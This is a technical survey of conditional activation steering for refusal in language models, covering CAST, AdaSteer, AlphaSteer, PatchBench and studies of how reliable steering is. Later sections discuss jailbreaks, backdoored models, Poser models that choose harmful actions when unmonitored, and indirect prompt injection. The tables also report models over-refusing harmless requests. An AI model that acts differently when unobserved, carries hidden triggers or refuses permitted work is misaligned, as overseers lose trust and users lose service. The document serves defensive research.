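CAST uses a refusal vector, v, and a condition vector, c, which represents a class of requests. Lee and colleagues build both from contrasting examples, taking the direction in which the activations vary most instead of a difference of means. For the refusal vector, they add the opening words of a refusal or a helpful reply to ordinary instructions and record the activations at those words. For the condition vector, they average the activations over the whole request, because any part of it may reveal the subject.

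When a request arrives, the model processes it up to an early layer, where CAST computes a score s:

s = cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c

h′ = h + αv if s passes a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise

Suppose c is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4). Its projection onto c is (3, 0), and the cosine is (3 × 3) ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.6. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection points the other way too. The score therefore measures how closely an activation lines up with c, regardless of sign. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection, which changes the exact values.)

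Depending on the layer, either a high or a low score can mark the class. Lee and colleagues try many combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keep the one that best separates their training examples. Useful thresholds differ greatly between models. They were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful requests in Zephyr.

### One rule worked through

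One possible rule is "if the request is not about legal advice, refuse". To build a condition vector for legal requests, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,200 ordinary instructions to be about law, health, sex, hate speech or crime. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being" in the health version. They contrasted 700 legal versions with their counterparts in the other categories, including the original instructions, and kept 500 per category for testing.

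In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion weights, the search selected layer 4 and a threshold of 0.021, with legal requests scoring below the threshold. Adding the refusal vector when the score is below the threshold would make the model refuse legal requests. The rule is to refuse all other requests, so the developer adds the vector when the score is above the threshold.

Suppose the copyright request scores 0.015 and the digestion request 0.030. The copyright request is below the threshold, so CAST does nothing and the model answers. The digestion request is above it, so CAST makes the model decline by adding 1.7 times the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24 for every token of the reply. CAST checks the condition only once, while the model reads the request, so the check adds little computation.

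The reversed rule also covers subjects missing from the training data, since it refuses any question that does not look like a legal one. Lee and colleagues tested this on gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked, but its reliability depended on the permitted subject. A model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal questions, because hate speech differs more from everything else in the test. For most subjects, the method beat a prompt telling the model what to answer and what to refuse.

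Developers can also combine rules, for example by adding the refusal vector if a request matches either the hate speech condition or the legal one. They can subtract the vector for subjects the model refuses needlessly. However, Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding refusals worked less well alongside rules for removing them.

### Refusal rates with and without the condition

The most complete results are for a simpler rule, refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful requests, each paired with a random ordinary instruction. They tested seven models on 450 other harmful requests and 500 other ordinary instructions. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of ordinary instructions refused.

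| Model | Unsteered | Vector on every request | Vector with condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
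| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

The condition removed nearly all the over-refusal and kept most of the added refusals of harmful requests. It worked even in NeuralDaredevil, a model whose developer had removed the refusal direction from its weights and then trained it further.

Lee and colleagues also ran two models with extensive safety training on the same requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2 per cent of the harmful requests and 2.0 per cent of the harmless ones, while Llama 2 13B refused 88.4 and 3.0 per cent. Most of the conditionally steered models had refusal rates in that range. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between different models, whose developers may have defined harm differently. The condition also had an advantage, because a language model wrote its training examples by varying requests from Sorry-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied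 the harmful test requests.

The percentages may all be too high. Besides using a classifier, Lee and colleagues counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so they would have counted a reply that gave a warning and then complied. The harmless requests were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. For example, a condition could separate an instruction to name two countries that use the euro from a request for insults by vocabulary alone.

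### Scaling the push to the request

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, for example with role play, computer code or a cipher. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found that CAST often failed to detect jailbreaks. Across seven kinds, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 41.4 per cent of attempts without steering and 42.0 per cent with CAST. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose from 30.3 to 34.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to CAST learning its condition from openly harmful requests, while jailbreaks imitate harmless ones.

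Their own method, AdaSteer, measures each activation along two directions. The refusal direction, d₁, is the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The harm direction, d₂, is the difference between harmless and harmful requests, all of which the model answered. This keeps the decision to answer the same on both sides, so d₂ mainly reflects harm. With μ as the average activation for harmful requests that the model answered, the two positions are:

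p₁ = (h − μ) · d₁

p₂ = (h − μ) · d₂

AdaSteer then computes a steering strength from each position p with a linear formula, λ = wp + b, where the constants w and b differ between the two directions. It steers more strongly towards refusing when a jailbreak lies further from refusal along d₁, and more strongly towards answering when a request looks more harmless along d₂.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first direction, d₁, was not enough to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. The average positions of different jailbreaks along d₁ ranged from −26 to −75, and those of three sets of harmless requests fell within that range, between −41 and −51. Along d₂, the jailbreaks averaged between −13 and −26, and the harmless requests between +6 and +18. The activations therefore contained information about harm even when the model was answering the request.

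With AdaSteer, Qwen resisted 91.7 per cent of the jailbreaks and Gemma 85.9 per cent. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that Qwen answered fell from 95.0 to 91.1 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 86.3 to 92.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the method on a small separate set of jailbreaks, which may explain part of its lead over CAST.

AdaSteer appears to steer along two directions, but its formula shows otherwise. The vector it adds to encourage answering is the projection of d₂ onto the line of d₁, so it is a multiple of d₁:

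h′ = h + λ₁d₁ + λ₂(d₁ · d₂)d₁ = h + [λ₁ + λ₂(d₁ · d₂)]d₁

At each layer, AdaSteer adds one refusal vector at a variable strength. The harm direction helps determine that strength, but AdaSteer never shifts activations along it.

### A constraint that protects harmless requests

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a push from the activation itself:

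h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. To meet the first requirement, they collect many harmless activations, find the directions in which these have almost no component (their null space), and let Δ respond only to those directions. To meet the second, they fit Δ by least squares, which brings Δh as close as possible to r for harmful requests.

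Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one is (3, 4). Only the second number distinguishes harmful from harmless, so Δ can multiply r by a quarter of that number. This adds nothing to the harmless activations, r to the harmful one, and half of r to an ambiguous one at (3, 2).

The general solution has the same form because every harmful example has the same target, r. The least-squares solution therefore reduces to Δh = (w · h)r for some list of weights w. This means AlphaSteer also adds a single refusal vector, scaled by the linear score w · h. The score is near 0 for requests that resemble the harmless examples and near 1 for those that resemble the harmful ones.

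In Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer raised resistance to seven kinds of jailbreak from 20.6 to 97.3 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96 to 95 per cent. Adding the refusal vector to every request stopped all the jailbreaks but lowered GSM8K accuracy to 1 per cent.

All three models tested with CAST scored zero on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test. Sheng and colleagues think the condition wrongly classified mathematics problems as malicious requests. Lee and colleagues had trained and tested it on ordinary instructions, so they could have missed such a failure. But a score of exactly zero in every model may also mean that the threshold was badly set. In later tests by another group, CAST had little effect on general knowledge.

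### Deciding for each token and each number

CAST makes one decision per request, so it cannot respond to a reply that starts well and goes wrong later. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), or DSAS, uses a probe to set the steering strength for each token. Developers can see which tokens triggered the steering. In its tests on three models, DSAS gave a better balance than AlphaSteer between changing the behaviour and preserving general knowledge.

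Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a classifier to find a boundary m along the steering direction v̂. They steer a token only if its component ρ = h · v̂ falls below m. One of their two methods reflects the token to the other side:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ is below m, and h′ = h otherwise

With m = 3 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 5, a token at 2.9 moves to 3.1, and a token at 4 doesn't move. The other method moves every token below the boundary to the same target value.

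Herbster and colleagues tested honesty and compassion rather than refusal, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Both methods preserved general ability better than constant steering, with one exception. When they steered Llama towards honesty, moving tokens to a fixed target damaged its general ability, because activations from neutral text also lay near or below the boundary. The reflecting method did less damage because it barely moves tokens near the boundary.

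Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, go further and decide separately whether to steer each number in an activation. They first exclude numbers whose values do not reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour. They then compare each remaining number's current value with its typical values under each behaviour, and steer it only if it fits the unwanted behaviour better. For example, if a number averages 1 in polite text and 4 in toxic text, with the same spread in both, they change it when its value is 3.5 but not when it is 1.5.

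Fereidouni and colleagues add this selection to an existing condition, such as CAST or DSAS. Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS lowered this to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with GAPS to 0.48 per cent. For each method, they report the steering strength that reduced toxicity most within fixed limits on the loss of fluency and knowledge. Choosing the strength from the results probably makes all the methods look slightly better than they are. They did not test refusal, so it is unclear whether selecting individual numbers would help with it.

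### PatchBench

Most of these tests compare harmful requests with harmless ones that look quite different. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, which makes the two much harder to tell apart.

The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, removed unsuitable ones, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, a separate model that classifies requests and replies, flagged 6,380 replies as harmful help. A language model ranked these by how harmful they were, and the researchers checked the top 200 for each model by hand. They kept 50 confirmed failures per model, or 400 in all. A developer would therefore have a real reason to change how the model responds to these requests.

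For each failure, another language model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five are harmless requests with the same structure as the original, and five are harmless requests that reuse its most alarming words. Two scores then describe each steered model:

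harmful variants refused = refusals ÷ 20, counting the original request and its 19 variants

harmless neighbours answered = replies that are not refusals ÷ 10

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four models, giving each model 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts based on 50 failures. Each table cell shows the percentage of harmful variants refused, then the percentage of harmless neighbours answered, both averaged over the 50 failures.

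| Model | Unsteered | Vector on every request | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

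Steering Gemma unconditionally raised its refusals of harmful variants from 18.2 to 87.1 per cent, but cut the share of harmless neighbours it answered from 98.8 to 28.4 per cent. With AdaSteer, Gemma refused about as many harmful variants and still answered 86.7 per cent of the harmless neighbours, so a good condition for when to steer makes a large difference. No condition did well in Llama. Even the most selective method, AlphaSteer, made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours.

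This damage may not show up on a general test. CAST lowered Llama's score on harmless neighbours by 26.3 percentage points, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points. Gemma's score fell by 22.0 points on harmless neighbours and 0.52 on MMLU. Few MMLU questions resemble a harmful request, so they would rarely trigger the condition.

In all four models, AlphaSteer beat CAST on both PatchBench scores, but its MMLU score fell further. In Gemma, it kept 94.8 per cent of the harmless neighbours but lost 10.2 points on MMLU. AlphaSteer protects requests that resemble its harmless examples, which here were ordinary instructions and questions from a dataset about refusals. Multiple-choice exam questions may be too different from these to be protected.

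The kinds of mistakes also varied. AlphaSteer in Llama mostly refused harmless requests that shared a harmful request's structure, and rarely refused those that shared only its words. CAST in Gemma was more sensitive to the words.

Canesse and colleagues repeated the tests with neighbours written by GPT-4o. The other methods' average scores for harmless neighbours changed by at most 2 points, but CAST's average fell from 80.3 to 73.9 per cent, and its score in Llama fell from 70.8 to 60.6. They regard the differences as marginal, but the ten-point drop in Llama suggests that CAST's condition depends on how a request is phrased.

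The ranking of methods may also depend on steering strength. In the much larger Llama-4-Scout, the model still answered 94.5 per cent of harmless neighbours under the unconditional vector, which steers every request, but only 74.8 per cent under AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer also stopped more harmful variants, 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent. Results are given for only one strength per method, so the unconditional vector may have been weaker in this model. Comparing the methods at several strengths would show whether one is more selective.

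The scoring seems reliable, since WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6 per cent of 202 replies. But the second score counts any reply that is not a refusal, so it does not show whether the reply was correct or even coherent.

### The condition is a classifier

CAST sorts requests into two groups, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer give each request a score. All three use the result to control how strongly to add a refusal vector. The sorting or scoring step is therefore a classifier, and its errors largely determine which requests the steered model refuses. The same was true of the probes used to decide when to steer a model towards "I don't know".

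PatchBench makes it possible to estimate these errors, because Canesse and colleagues used the same refusal vector and strength for CAST as for unconditional steering. Let q be the share of harmless neighbours that trigger the condition. Gemma should then behave like the steered model on that share and like the unsteered model on the rest:

76.8 = q × 28.4 + (1 − q) × 98.8

This gives q = 0.31, so roughly 31 per cent of the harmless neighbours wrongly triggered the condition in Gemma. The same calculation gives roughly 58 per cent for the harmful variants. In Llama the estimates are 53 per cent for the harmless neighbours and 88 per cent for the harmful variants. These figures are approximate because they assume that requests triggering the condition respond to the vector like any others, and because CAST may have steered slightly fewer layers.

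The threshold is unlikely to be the main problem, because Canesse and colleagues tuned it on separate prompts that included the same kinds of neighbours. But they made the condition vector by contrasting harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which differ in subject and wording as well as intent. Contrasting each harmful request with its harmless neighbours might give a better detector, just as matched pairs gave stronger vectors for abstention.

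Once a system has classified a request as forbidden, it could refuse without a steering vector by returning a fixed message. This would refuse every request that the condition detects. Steering is less reliable. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal vector to Danube for all harmful requests, the model refused only 77.1 per cent of them. Steering does let the model word its own refusal, and varying the vector's strength can leave doubtful cases partly to the model. PatchBench did not include a fixed message as a baseline, so it remains unclear whether these advantages justify the extra step.

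PatchBench also did not test a separate input classifier, although WildGuard can classify requests as well as replies. A separate classifier requires running another model, whereas a condition uses activations that the model already computes. Those activations also contain information about the request, and AdaSteer's harm direction suggests that this information can be useful even when the model is about to comply. But a disguised request that misleads the model may also mislead a detector that uses its activations, while an independent classifier might still recognise the request.

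Sheng and colleagues compare AlphaSteer with one trained defence, Circuit Breaker, which changes a model's weights to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. In Qwen2.5-7B, Circuit Breaker resisted 86.6 per cent of jailbreaks, against 97.3 per cent for AlphaSteer. It also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 96 to 17 per cent. AlphaSteer did better on both measures in the other two models as well. But Circuit Breaker lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 79 to 73 per cent, so the Qwen version may have been poorly tuned.

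Adding a condition also means steering needs more data, which reduces one of its advantages over fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 harmful requests for their main condition, and Canesse and colleagues used 1,500 pairs for each model. Either dataset would be enough for a modest fine-tuning run. However, Lee and colleagues found that performance soon stopped improving as they added examples, so a developer might need fewer. The policy is still easier to change than with fine-tuning, because a developer can move the threshold or add a subject without retraining the model.

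## One vector across many prompts

Even when a steering condition restricts a vector to the right prompts, the vector's effect may vary from prompt to prompt. Most early work on steering reported the average effect over a whole test set, which can be large even if the vector shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some prompts. A developer who wants to replace fine-tuning with steering needs to know how often this happens.

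### The effect on each prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's character and attitudes, such as whether it would take a small reward now over a larger one later. For each set, they computed a difference of means from answers that showed the trait and answers that did not. They then added the vector to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recording a logit gap each time:

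gap = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

The slope of a straight line through these gaps is the steerability. Here is an invented example with three prompts and three strengths.

| Prompt | Gap at −1 | Gap at 0 | Gap at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.83 |

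The average slope of 0.83 looks good even though the vector pushes prompt C the wrong way. The gap on prompt C stays above zero at every strength, so the model still prefers the answer that shows the trait. The share of prompts pushed the wrong way therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions that go wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between prompts for every trait and was negative for some prompts. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the prompts, about as many as a vector unrelated to the trait would. Steering hardly affected many traits. They suggest that the data may have been too poor, that the model may not represent these traits as directions, or that what people regard as one trait may be several inside the model.

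Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector might work better when the answer showing the trait was labeled "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Vectors were also tested under new prompts that included instructions encouraging or discouraging the trait. Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

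These experiments measured stated attitudes, and the results may not apply to actions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of making a steering vector in four open models. The directions that changed what a model reported about its appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed the risks it took. Refusal seems much easier to steer than most of the traits Tan and colleagues tested, since one vector can make some models refuse almost every harmless request. Steering is less dependable for tool calls, because a vector that stopped every call on short prompts stopped far fewer in long sessions.

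### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. They used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat, making each vector from 250 pairs of answers and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of all test questions, depending on how the training prompts were written. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. Braun describes the experiments more fully in a thesis released in 2026.

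Directional agreement is a useful predictor. Each pair of answers gives an activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector.

Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.8 with it. For another behaviour, the differences are (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8). All four differences have a length of 5, but the second average is only (1.4, 0), and the cosines are 0.28. Most of the difference between the two answers in each pair has cancelled out, so adding the average produces little of the change that either pair required.

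Braun also measured this cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the vector. This ratio is 1.25 for the first behaviour in the example and about 3.6 for the second. In Llama, it was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. When all the differences have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the directional agreement, or average cosine. Lengths varied little within a dataset, so the ratios imply average cosines of under 0.25 for the least steerable datasets and roughly 0.5 for the most steerable, where a typical difference was still about 60 degrees from the vector.

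The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two averages and computes:

d′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread within each group

Here, d′ is the same idea as the sensitivity score for tool calls, applied to activations instead of decisions. If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1. If both groups follow a normal curve, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2 per cent of the activations when d′ is 4 and about 31 per cent when d′ is 1.

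Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions pushed the wrong way. Datasets with higher agreement or better separation were more steerable. The lengths of the differences varied by similar amounts in steerable and unsteerable datasets, which suggests that the main problem was variation in direction, not that some prompts needed a longer push than others.

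Braun concludes that steering fails when one straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. A fixed vector cannot make a change that needs to differ between prompts. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in one old model. Noisy or badly written questions could also cause both low agreement between prompts and poor steering.

Other linear classifiers found directions that separated the two groups completely, even for traits for which steering worked badly. This gives little reason for encouragement, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations and measured separation on the same activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever they represent.

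Directional agreement can also rise without a clear improvement in steering. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the trait. These additions raised the agreement between pairs, and with some formats ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, but no format was clearly better at steering. The encouraging prompts all contained similar extra text, which probably gave the differences a shared component largely unrelated to the trait. A developer can therefore use agreement to compare behaviours under one prompt format, but it is not a reliable way to choose between formats.

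### A consistent vector for the wrong thing

A vector can also have a strong and consistent effect that differs from the intended one. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show this with simple logic problems in which the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

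Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct labelled every conclusion as following from its premise, so it was almost perfect on rules where that was the right answer and always wrong on the others. Yuan and Vlachos made a vector from the difference between successful and failed attempts. Applying it only to the rules the model got wrong raised accuracy on those rules from zero to 100 per cent.

In a test called cross-rule transfer, the same vector was applied to rules that the model already handled correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model now labelled many valid conclusions as contradictions. If steering had improved the model's reasoning, these answers should have stayed correct. A vector made from the main axis of variation instead of the difference of means lowered accuracy to 44.2 per cent. On three other reasoning tests, steering had the same effect as adding a constant to the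 score of one answer label.

This happened because success and failure in the training data coincided almost exactly with the two labels, so the vector captured the choice of label. The same can happen with any yes-or-no decision where a model's errors are all of one kind. If an agent errs only by failing to call a tool, a vector made from its successes and failures may only encourage calls. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the two labels within both the successes and the failures, which requires some examples of each combination.

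The largest drop comes from a very small model, steered at layer 13 of 16. That late in the network, a vector can influence little besides the choice of label. But steering at earlier layers had weak and unspecific effects, so it was no better at correcting the model's reasoning. Testing a vector on decisions that are already right takes little effort, and it would have shown that several of the refusal and tool-call vectors only shifted a threshold.

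### One vector at several strengths

Increasing α does not necessarily produce more of the same behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write a response with negative sentiment. At each strength, the vector produces only the behaviour for the corresponding task.

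To see how this is possible, let c be the strength, and suppose that later layers compute two quantities:

negative tone = max(0, 1 − |c − 1|)

formal style = max(0, 1 − |c − 3|)

The vector's direction stays the same, but the text is negative at c = 1, neither negative nor formal at c = 2, and formal at c = 3. Real models can compute functions like this because each layer contains nonlinear steps.

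Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a task of their own but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers use the two numbers x and y as follows:

first behaviour = max(0, x − y)

second behaviour = max(0, y − x)

third behaviour = max(0, x + y − 1)

Either vector alone produces only its own behaviour. Their sum, (1, 1), produces only the third.

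A developer who wants to adjust a refusal vector's strength cannot be sure from tests at 1 and 2 how the model will behave at 1.5 or 3. Likewise, a vector for refusing legal questions and another for admitting ignorance might each work as intended in separate tests but have unexpected effects when used together.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties by adjusting each vector's numbers in training until the desired responses became likely. The results therefore prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. A difference of means might represent a behaviour more naturally. Hewitt disagrees, arguing that averages in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely.

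The evidence on ordinary vectors is less worrying. Adjusting the strength of the tool-call vectors mostly gave graded control over the model's behavior across a useful range, except at one layer of Qwen3-4B. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly and objects only to relying on it. Developers should test every strength and combination that will be available in use.

### Switching off hidden behaviour

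A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Someone who downloads a model may suspect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, which makes it hard to collect examples for fine-tuning. A single vector that suppressed the behaviour on every prompt would be useful in this case.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which individuals often upload after removing the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among the other changes to their weights.

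The first direction tested was based on six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than using random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction that helps to detect a behaviour does not necessarily control it, as was also the case with the probes for unsolvable mathematics problems.

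A direction made from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could filter it out instead. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a steered model's written answers. A vector could therefore appear harmless on such a benchmark even if it had made the model much worse at ordinary conversation.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success, using steering vectors to make about 80 per cent of backdoored responses safe. They worked with pairs of related models fine-tuned on the same backdoor datasets and could transfer vectors from one model to the other. Having the backdoor data made their task much easier than it would be for an ordinary user.

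*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a test closer to the user's problem. It uses a model from Poser, a collection for studying models that behave well only when monitored. The model chooses a harmful action if the prompt implies that nobody is watching and a harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained each vector to make the harmful choice more likely on one prompt where the model had behaved well. They then tested the effects of adding and subtracting the vector.

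| Model's usual choice | Vector | Share of choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Added | 93.4% |
| Harmful | Subtracted | 83.4% |
| Harmless | Subtracted | 1.1% |
| Harmful | Added | 15.9% |

The first two changes are the intended ones, and the other two are side effects. Subtracting the vector stopped most of the hidden behaviour and barely affected choices that were already harmless. Poser reports an earlier attempt to find such a vector by contrastive activation addition, using only prompts where the model behaved well. That attempt failed because both adding and subtracting the vector caused harmful choices.

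These results come from the best vector in one model, and vectors trained on other prompts gave weaker results. The researchers needed no example of the trigger, but they knew which harmful choice to train towards. A user who does not know what a backdoor does could not repeat the procedure.

### Fixing the strength before the test

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) fixes the layer and strength before the final test so that the choice of settings cannot inflate the results. The experiments cover seven behaviours, including refusal and deference to the user's opinions, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

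Raj first chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most on a validation set. With the layer fixed, Raj measured how different steering strengths affected accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the possible loss of accuracy on each benchmark within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength both met the limit and improved the behaviour, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then tested the chosen settings, without further adjustment, on new questions.

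The budget applies to a pessimistic estimate of the loss. Suppose steering lowers measured accuracy by 1 point, but the true loss could plausibly be 2.5 points because of sampling error. The setting then fails the 1-point budget and passes the 3-point budget.

The changes in behaviour carried over very well from the validation set to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the effects on each (1 would mean exactly the same order). Preserving the models' abilities was harder. A setting survived if it still changed the behaviour and met the budget on all three benchmarks. Among the settings that involved any steering, 37.5 per cent survived with a 1-point budget, 72.7 per cent with 3 points and 76.8 per cent with 5 points.

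The low figure for the 1-point budget may partly reflect the small size of the benchmarks. If steering changed 5 per cent of answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss would be zero, but the pessimistic estimate would still be a loss of about 1 point. A harmless vector could therefore easily fail. Benchmark size explains less well why about a quarter of the settings still failed at the larger budgets.

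Raj's vectors had much larger effects than three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors made after shuffling the labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The effects therefore came from the learned directions. Some settings that protected performance on the three benchmarks damaged abilities that Raj had not protected. The behaviour also changed less consistently in free writing than in multiple-choice answers.

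Raj's correlation of 0.945 is compatible with the wide variation that Tan and colleagues found, because it compares average effects. If a vector pushes 70 per cent of prompts the right way and 30 per cent the wrong way, it may well do the same on new questions and so have a very stable average. A developer can trust such an average to predict the overall refusal rate, but not how the model will treat a particular request.

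### Making vectors more reliable

Defenders of steering argue that these failures come from poor vectors and that developers can make or select better ones, for example by writing better training pairs. Itai and colleagues found that vectors from closely matched questions affected abstention more than vectors from separate datasets. Braun tried seven formats that all began with the same questions and found no clear gain in reliability. Removing unrelated differences therefore seems to help more than adding instructions or examples around the same pair. But Itai and colleagues measured overall abstention rates, so matched pairs may have strengthened the average effect without making it more even across prompts.

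Another option is to train the vector directly. Hewitt, though critical of the linear view, cites several studies in which trained vectors steered better than differences of means and reduced text quality less. The Poser results are consistent with this. But Hewitt's own experiments show that training can produce vectors whose effects change completely with strength, so trained vectors need at least as much testing as differences of means. Training a vector also makes steering more like fine-tuning, since both adjust numbers to make chosen responses more likely, though a vector has far fewer numbers to adjust.

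Developers can also reject bad vectors before using them. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, applies this approach to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file an agent will read. Whether to obey them is again a yes-or-no decision. Russinovich makes a direction for each model from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, and keeps it only if it passes preset tests of its effect on that decision and on the model's abilities. The system then subtracts the direction at every token a tool returns.

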